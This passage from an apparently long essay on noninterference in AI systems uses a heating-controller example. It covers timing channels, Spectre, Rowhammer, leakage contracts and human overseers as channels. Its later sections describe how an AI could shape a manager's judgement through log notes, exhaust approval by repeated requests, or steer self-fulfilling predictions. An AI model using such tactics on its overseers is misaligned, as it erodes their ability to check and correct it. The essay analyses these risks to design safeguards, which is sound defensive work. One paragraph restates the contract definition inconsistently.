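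Connecting this theorem to the real kernel has been slow. Heiser's *seL4 Research Update* (2022) listed the connection as in progress. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* reports that the work stopped when its funding ran out and restarted in January 2025 with money from a German government agency. Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026) reported that the proof for the abstract specification was still under way, with the C code to follow.

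Part of the delay came from a clash with the existing proofs. Many of them rely on memory reads leaving the state unchanged, but the team's earlier approach recorded each address touched, so every read changed the state. More than 685 breakages remained when the team gave up on this approach. The new approach is to fix the permitted addresses in advance and prove that the kernel's objects never refer to anything outside them. There is now a good theory of how a kernel can prevent timing channels, but no finished proof that seL4 does.

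Ordinary chips couldn't support such a proof. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors the group tested had no instruction for resetting some parts of the core, so some channels could not be closed. Engineers at ETH Zürich have added such an instruction, called `fence.t`, to an open processor design. Buckley and colleagues report that it closes all known timing channels of this kind on that processor and adds 0.4% to the silicon. The company PlanV plans to verify the circuit that implements `fence.t`.

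Timing can also let information flow backwards through a one-way connection. Suppose the policy lets the lock program write to a shared area of memory that the heating program can only read. The heating program's reads can change what is in the cache, so the lock program's next access may be faster or slower. In the group's tests, copying the data between separate areas removed this channel, at an overhead of roughly 19–34% per page of memory.

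### Two failures below the instruction level

Most proofs about software model the machine only down to its *instruction set*, the instructions a processor accepts and their effects on registers and memory. Two discoveries showed how much can go wrong below that level.

Spectre, which became public in 2018, affected confidentiality. A processor often reaches a test before the data needed to settle it has arrived. To save time, the processor guesses the result and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it undoes the effects on registers and memory, but not those on the cache. A proof at the instruction level may correctly show that a program never reads the tenant's door code, but the processor may still read it briefly after a wrong guess, and the time taken by later operations may then depend on the door code. Reineke (2026) writes in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* that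 data can leak even if the program's execution "logically does not depend upon it".

Rowhammer affected integrity. Memory chips store bits as electric charges, in rows so close together that heavy use of one row can flip bits in its neighbours. Kim and colleagues reported the effect in 2014 and found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015, researchers at Google showed that an ordinary program could use it to take control of a computer.

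Rowhammer breaks the basic assumption, rarely stated in proofs, that writing to one address does not change any other and that reading changes nothing. Frame conditions in program verification rely on this assumption, and so does the confinement lemma for type systems. With Rowhammer, a command that the type system accepts might assign only to untrusted variables and still flip a bit in a trusted one.

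Neither discovery revealed a mathematical error. The theorems applied to machines that follow the instruction set and have no other relevant behaviour, and the machines on sale did not meet both conditions.

### Hardware-software contracts

A *leakage contract* supplements the instruction set with a list of what each instruction may reveal. For example, it might specify that every memory access reveals its address and every division reveals its divisor. Running a program then produces a sequence of revealed values as well as a result.

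Let C(s) be this sequence when the program starts in state s, and let A(s) be everything an attacker observes on the real chip, such as when each instruction finishes. The chip satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states s and t with the same hidden hardware state,

C(s) = C(t) implies A(s) = A(t).

Let C(s) be what the contract allows a program to leak when it runs from state s, and let A(s) be what an attacker observes when it runs on the chip. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program, A(s) = A(t) whenever C(s) = C(t). A program is secure under the contract if C(s) = C(t) whenever s and t differ only in private data. If both conditions hold, A(s) = A(t) for any such s and t, so the attacker learns nothing about the private data. The chip designer can prove the first condition without knowing the program, and the programmer can prove the second without knowing how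 the chip works. For integrity, the AI's set-point takes the place of the private data, and the lock program takes the place of the attacker.

Reineke's example is a small processor on which a division takes 32 cycles, unless the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes a single cycle. Suppose the heating program divides by the AI's set-point, numbered from 0 to 15. The program will finish 31 cycles earlier for the two lowest set-points than for the other 14. Two different contracts are correct for this processor:

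| What the heating program divides by | Contract: a division reveals its divisor | Contract: a division reveals whether its divisor is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | secure | secure |
| the set-point number plus 2 | insecure | secure |
| the set-point number | insecure | insecure |

The more precise contract accepts more harmless programs, but a chip designer who promises it has less freedom to change the divider later.

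Both the program and the processor must satisfy the contract. No chip can protect a program that waits one second for one secret and 100 seconds for another. Before Spectre, cryptographers in effect followed an informal contract. They avoided using secrets to choose branches or memory addresses, or as inputs to instructions whose timing varies. Spectre showed that modern processors didn't satisfy this contract. Newer contracts also describe what a processor may do after a wrong prediction.

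So far, researchers have proved contracts of this kind only for fairly simple open-source processors. Commercial designs are secret and probably too complex for current methods. Intel and Arm offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, but Reineke notes that these modes don't rule out timing variation caused by guessing.

For commercial chips, researchers rely on testing instead. They run a program on two inputs that the contract treats as equivalent and look for any difference. These tests have found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies the same idea to open designs before anyone manufactures them.

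Leakage contracts don't solve Rowhammer. They assume the machine carries out its instructions correctly, and a flipped bit means that it hasn't. The existing proofs also cover only the processor's logic, while the disturbance happens between charges in the memory chips, which are separate from the processor. Manufacturers can refresh the charges more often or add error-correcting codes, which make harmful flips rarer but don't guarantee that they can't happen.

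### Circuits that evolved to use omitted effects

People who exploit Spectre and Rowhammer look for flaws, but a search process that isn't designed to find flaws can also come to depend on effects that a description of the system leaves out.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Thompson used a chip whose logic software can rearrange. An evolutionary algorithm tested random arrangements of 100 of its cells, kept those that scored best at telling a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, and varied them to produce the next generation. The circuits had no clock, which a human designer would normally use for such a task. After a few thousand generations, one circuit worked almost perfectly.

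Thompson then held individual cells at a fixed value to find out which ones mattered. Some mattered even though the circuit diagram showed no chain of connections from them to the output, so they must have acted through some physical route, perhaps the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, used a similar method to look for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. One of the successful circuits had become a radio receiver. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, and amplified those signals instead of generating its own wave.

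Both searches scored circuits by their behaviour on real hardware, so they could select for any effect that improved the score, without a model of physics or any intention of bypassing the digital description. The same could happen with the heating AI if its designers trained it in the real building. Suppose the building uses less energy when the door stays shut, and some pattern of set-points happens to jam the wireless controller. Training could favour that pattern even though nothing in the AI represents the lock.

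The circuits are good evidence that optimisation can find omitted variables by accident, but weaker evidence that it will use them to affect protected ones. They used hidden effects to do the job they had been given, and there is no sign that they disturbed anything else. An algorithm that scores its candidates only in a simulation gets no reward for using effects that the simulation lacks, though it may exploit errors in the simulation. A designer can also make it harder for candidates to rely on the quirks of one chip by testing each of them on several chips at different temperatures.

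### Adding each channel once it is known

Engineers can add each channel to the model when somebody discovers it, and this has worked fairly well. The model that Buckley and colleagues published in 2023 includes the caches that the 2013 seL4 model left out. Reineke describes a contract for power consumption, which researchers have used to verify a small processor called Ibex. Each addition makes an unstated assumption explicit and gives chip designers a requirement they can try to meet.

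Time protection also improves on adding channels one at a time, because its rule applies to the hardware state that channels pass through. If the kernel divides or resets all such state, it also blocks undiscovered channels that use it. But a designer who overlooks even one buffer when building the reset creates the same problem as the forgotten registers.

Testing can't show that a model of what a processor leaks is complete. Reineke describes a project on leaks connected with exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program. The researchers started with a simple model of what a processor might reveal and extended it each time a test found a leak that the model didn't predict. They discovered three vulnerabilities this way. Researchers using this method stop extending the model when the tests stop finding new leaks, whether or not it is complete.

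A proof also cannot establish that the list is complete, because that is a closure assumption. A more detailed model only moves the assumption down a level. A proof about C code assumes that the processor follows its instruction set. A proof about the processor's logic assumes that its transistors behave as ideal switches, and a proof about the transistors would need assumptions about heat, radiation and the charge in neighbouring cells. Even a proof from the laws of physics would have to describe each chip as it was made, including differences within the chip, since Thompson's circuit behaved differently in two parts of a single chip.

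Physical separation avoids much of this work. If the lock program has its own computer, the heating program can't affect it through a shared cache, shared memory or the end of a turn, and we can know this without a complete list of such channels. Other routes remain, such as a shared power supply, a network or the radio link to the valve, but an engineer can inspect cables and aerials much more easily than the inside of a processor. Buckley and colleagues also note that physical channels generally require access to the machine or at least proximity to it.

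## People who read the output

Noninterference proofs model a system as a machine that follows rules, but many AI outputs go to people. In the heating example, the building manager reads the log of set-points. Classical security models mostly assumed that readers like this could be trusted.

### Why the old models trusted readers

Sandhu notes that the Bell-LaPadula rules apply only to programs. An officer cleared for secret material can read a secret file in the morning, then log in at the unclassified level in the afternoon and write an unclassified memo. The rules stop every program in the afternoon session from opening the secret file, but they don't stop the officer from typing what they remember.

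According to course slides from LTH (2019), the engineering faculty of Lund University, the rules assume a subject that has no memory of its own and knows only the contents of the objects it is currently accessing. They can therefore only apply to a program, not a human being.

This was reasonable for secrets, because governments vet people before clearing them and a person can decide to keep a secret. Programs such as Harry's text editor were the bigger worry.

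This kind of trust is harder to justify for integrity, because the manager would have to stop the set-points from affecting any decision about locks or boilers. People can decide not to repeat what they have read, but they can't simply decide not to be influenced by it, and they may not notice the influence.

### How to label the building manager

Suppose the AI keeps flat A at 15 °C for three weeks. The manager reads the log, concludes that the tenant has moved out, orders a smaller boiler and asks the caretaker to change the lock. If the AI had chosen 18 °C, which the specification also allows, the manager would have done none of this.

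An information-flow policy could treat the manager like a program under Biba's low-water mark policy. The boiler order would then become untrusted, and so would the caretaker's work on the lock. This is label creep again, but unlike an agent using Kravchenko and colleagues' temporary branches, the manager can't discard what they have read. Within a few weeks, almost everyone who works in the building would be untrusted, and a lock that accepts only trusted commands would reject all their commands.

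The policy could instead treat the manager as an endorser, whose decisions are trusted whatever the manager has read. The building can then operate normally, but the guarantee for the lock is only as reliable as the manager's judgement.

When the endorser is a person, reading one output can also change the test they apply to later ones, whereas a program that checks set-points applies the same test to each. If the AI adds a note to the log that the sensor in flat A often reads low, the manager may stop treating low readings as a sign of trouble. The AI has then influenced how the manager will judge its later outputs.

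More specific labels help a little. The policy could treat the manager as an endorser for boiler orders only, and leave decisions about locks to a colleague who never sees the log. This works as long as the two of them don't discuss the log.

### People as sets of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people through nondeterminism, as a set of possible behaviours, because it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. Such a set is much easier to write down than an accurate model of a person, which they note would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

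As before, this approach works for safety properties. If a verifier proves that flat B stays between 15 and 23 °C whatever the manager does, even a persuasive log couldn't lead the manager to make the neighbours' flat colder than 15 °C.

Noninterference with the manager's decisions is a different claim. Let M be the set of things the manager might do, and let f(u) be what they actually do after reading set-point u. Noninterference requires

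f(u₁) = f(u₂) for any two set-points u₁ and u₂,

and knowing that f(u) is always in M doesn't establish this. If M contains four acts, there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, rules that the manager might follow for the 16 set-points. The set-point makes no difference under only four of them, those where the manager always does the same thing.

Even the safety proof depends on choosing M well. An engineer could base M on how managers normally behave, but the AI's outputs might change that behavior. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that road test results for self-driving cars may stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to the cars. If M instead includes everything a person could physically do, such as destroying the boiler, hardly any specification would hold.

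The best option may be to base M on the equipment. If the boiler's control panel has four buttons, the manager can press only those four, whatever they have come to believe. The assumption is then that the manager can't bypass the panel, which an engineer can check by inspecting it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that models of social phenomena can't be as rigorous as models of sensors.

### How much AI can change people's minds

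If noninterference with readers is unrealistic, researchers can still measure how large the influence is by randomly assigning people to different outputs, as in the information-flow experiments on websites.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models could change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, nine minutes long on average, with one of 19 models instructed to change their mind. Compared with a control group, the leading models of the time shifted opinions by about 9 to 12 points. In a follow-up one month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

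Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and those with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive than its message. In some conversations, a model generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Picking one of 12 replies takes only 3.6 bits, but doing so at every turn increased the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 points. The gain was smaller for the leading commercial models.

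People can also persuade each other, though apparently less effectively than AI can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), randomly chosen members of the public shifted opinions on UK policies by 4.7 points in text conversations, and AI shifted them by 8.2 points more.

The building manager's actions matter more than their opinions, so an engineer who wants to know whether an AI affects the manager's decisions should measure those decisions and not just ask what the manager thinks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. A persuasive conversation increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most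 signatures. For example, supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

These studies paid people to talk to a persuasive AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for several months. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. In an earlier task, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to half of them.

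| How the argument reached people | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Passing mentions over eight weeks | 0.034 |
| A paid task with a one-sided chatbot | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

The middle row concerns a different topic, so it is only roughly comparable. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly income, the eight weeks of mentions shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The single conversation shifted them by 21 points.

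Velez and colleagues attribute the small effect of the mentions mainly to a lack of opportunities. Only 60% of the participants in that group had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. But even if the entire effect came from that 60%, it would average only 0.057 standard deviations among them, so a lack of opportunities can't be the whole explanation. Brief mentions also seem much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

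The finding that a chatbot can't easily change its users' politics by stealth is reassuring, but less so for the manager, who reads the heating log as part of the job and so is more like the paid participants. The log may also influence the manager without persuasion. A manager who sees that a flat has been at 15 °C for three weeks has evidence that it is empty, and may act on it immediately. None of these experiments measured that kind of influence.

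### Approving too many requests

An agent that needs a person's approval to act may get it without persuading them. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that requiring approval for everything causes *approval fatigue*, in which people approve requests without checking them properly. They use this to argue for requiring fewer approvals, but they don't measure how quickly people stop checking.

Even a careful manager can approve a harmful request if the AI keeps trying. Suppose the manager catches 90% of harmful requests, independently each time. If the AI makes ten, the probability that the manager approves at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If fatigue reduces the manager's catch rate to 70%, the probability rises to 97%. By contrast, a program that checks proofs gives the same answer every time it receives the same request.

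An AI that decides how many requests to send also partly controls how tired the manager gets. A designer can limit the number of requests each day, or suspend the AI after the first harmful one. Fixed rules can handle routine requests, so the manager sees only unusual ones.

### The counterfactual Oracle

Announcing a prediction can make it true, as with the Oracle that named the best shares. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that such *self-fulfilling prophecies* give an AI an incentive to influence its readers, because it gets full reward for an accurate prediction even if the prediction caused the outcome.

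The same could happen in the building. Suppose the AI predicts next month's gas use, and the manager adopts the prediction as a budget and keeps to it. Any prediction within reason would then come true. An AI rewarded for accuracy would do equally well whichever prediction it chose, so it could decide how much gas the building uses.

The counterfactual Oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke designed, removes this incentive. It works as follows:

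1. Someone asks the Oracle to predict a quantity F, and the Oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, say with a probability of 1%.
3. If it hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until F is known and gives the reward −(F − o)², which is highest when the prediction is right.
4. Otherwise the Oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

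The expected reward is therefore

0.01 × E[−(F − o)² | nobody reads o],

which is highest when o is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the prediction. In the gas example, the best answer is the building's expected use without any prediction. There is only one such answer, so the AI no longer has a free choice.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the profits of fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, a company makes its normal profit. If people do read it, the profit becomes 70% of normal plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would normally make 6, there are three cases to compare:

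| Published prediction | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6, from the counterfactual Oracle | 7.8 |
| 10.5, from an Oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read it | 10.5 |

The last row follows from solving o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6o. The counterfactual Oracle still changes the profit, by 1.8 instead of 4.5, and the published prediction is now wrong.

Everitt and colleagues explain the difference with a causal diagram. The Oracle has an incentive to influence the world only if its answer affects the world and the world then affects its reward. The design removes the second link, but the Oracle's answer still affects whoever reads it, and noninterference concerns that first link. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a more general method that also leaves the AI's effect on the world in place. The AI works out which action would be best in a deliberately altered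 model of the world, then takes that action in the real one.

The design also depends on some practical conditions. If the device hides an answer, nobody may ask a second Oracle the same question, because the first might then predict what happens after people read the second one's answer. The Oracle must not be able to manipulate the automatic scoring. The outcome must be measurable even when nobody reads the answer. To find out whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to try it even when the answer is hidden.

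A prediction about a world where nobody reads it can still be useful. If the Oracle predicts that the pipes will freeze tonight, the manager turns up the heating and they don't freeze. The prediction was still right about what would have happened if nobody had read it.

### When the output is certainly correct

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written with the AI model Claude in about six weeks. The generalised hypothesis implies the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), users of the proof checker Lean independently compiled and confirmed the proof. It is about 17 million lines long, and mathematicians had not yet worked out its argument.

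The proof is correct, but that didn't determine how people reacted to it. DeepTech reports that at almost the same time, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the hypothesis for nearly 12 years hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript.

AI had already discouraged many early-career mathematicians. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), the MIT graduate students Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected getting an academic post to become harder. DeepTech adds that over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet more than 60% paid for it themselves.

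Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, takes the survey answers as a sign that the field is dying. That goes well beyond what the survey can show. The questionnaire began in one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it. Respondents also estimated their own chances of staying, and some who expect to leave may stay.

The survey can't establish the cause either, because it has no comparison group of similar mathematicians unaffected by the AI results. Other causes can produce equally large changes. In *Before the Exodus*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists after the US government disrupted research funding in early 2025. The share who said they were likely to stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. Mathematicians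 may also have been worried about money.

Still, the survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians believe AI has changed their prospects, and such beliefs can affect what they do next. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people again each year and recording who leaves. They could also randomly choose which students first read about a new AI result, though this would measure only the effect of the news, not of a changed job market.

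If the AI had produced a different valid proof of the same theorem, mathematicians would probably have reacted similarly. Noninterference might therefore hold under a definition that compares only valid proofs with each other, even if the announcement changed many careers. The effect would count as interference under the purge definition, which also compares the proof with no output. An analyst who cares about people's reactions needs to include the absence of output among the alternatives.

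### What a designer can restrict

A designer can't control what a reader concludes, but can control the circumstances in which they read and what they can do afterwards.

One such restriction limits who sees the output. The labels that Kravchenko and colleagues use already list authorised readers, so the heating log's label could include the boiler engineer but leave out whoever manages the locks. As with Bell and LaPadula's officer, the software can't stop the engineer from telling others what the log says.

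The output can also take a less persuasive form. A table of set-points gives the AI less room to persuade than a written report does, and a report gives it less than a conversation. Warnings may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests a general warning that people read before talking to a persuasive AI, and in one study adds information about that AI's specific motives.

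Timing can provide a stronger guarantee. If the manager has to make an irrevocable decision about the boiler before opening this month's log, that log can't affect the decision. The manager may still remember last month's log, so a complete guarantee would require someone who has never read any of the logs. That person would also have to decide without any useful information the logs contain.

Finally, a designer can limit what a reader's approval authorises. In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, for example, one-off approvals can't go beyond limits set in advance, and the system can require several people to approve. If the manager may approve set-points but the lock accepts commands only from the tenant, the manager's approval can't open the door electronically. Moon and Varshney's method could prove a rule like this for the software, whatever the AI writes to the manager, but the proof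 wouldn't cover what the manager does outside the software, such as phoning a locksmith.
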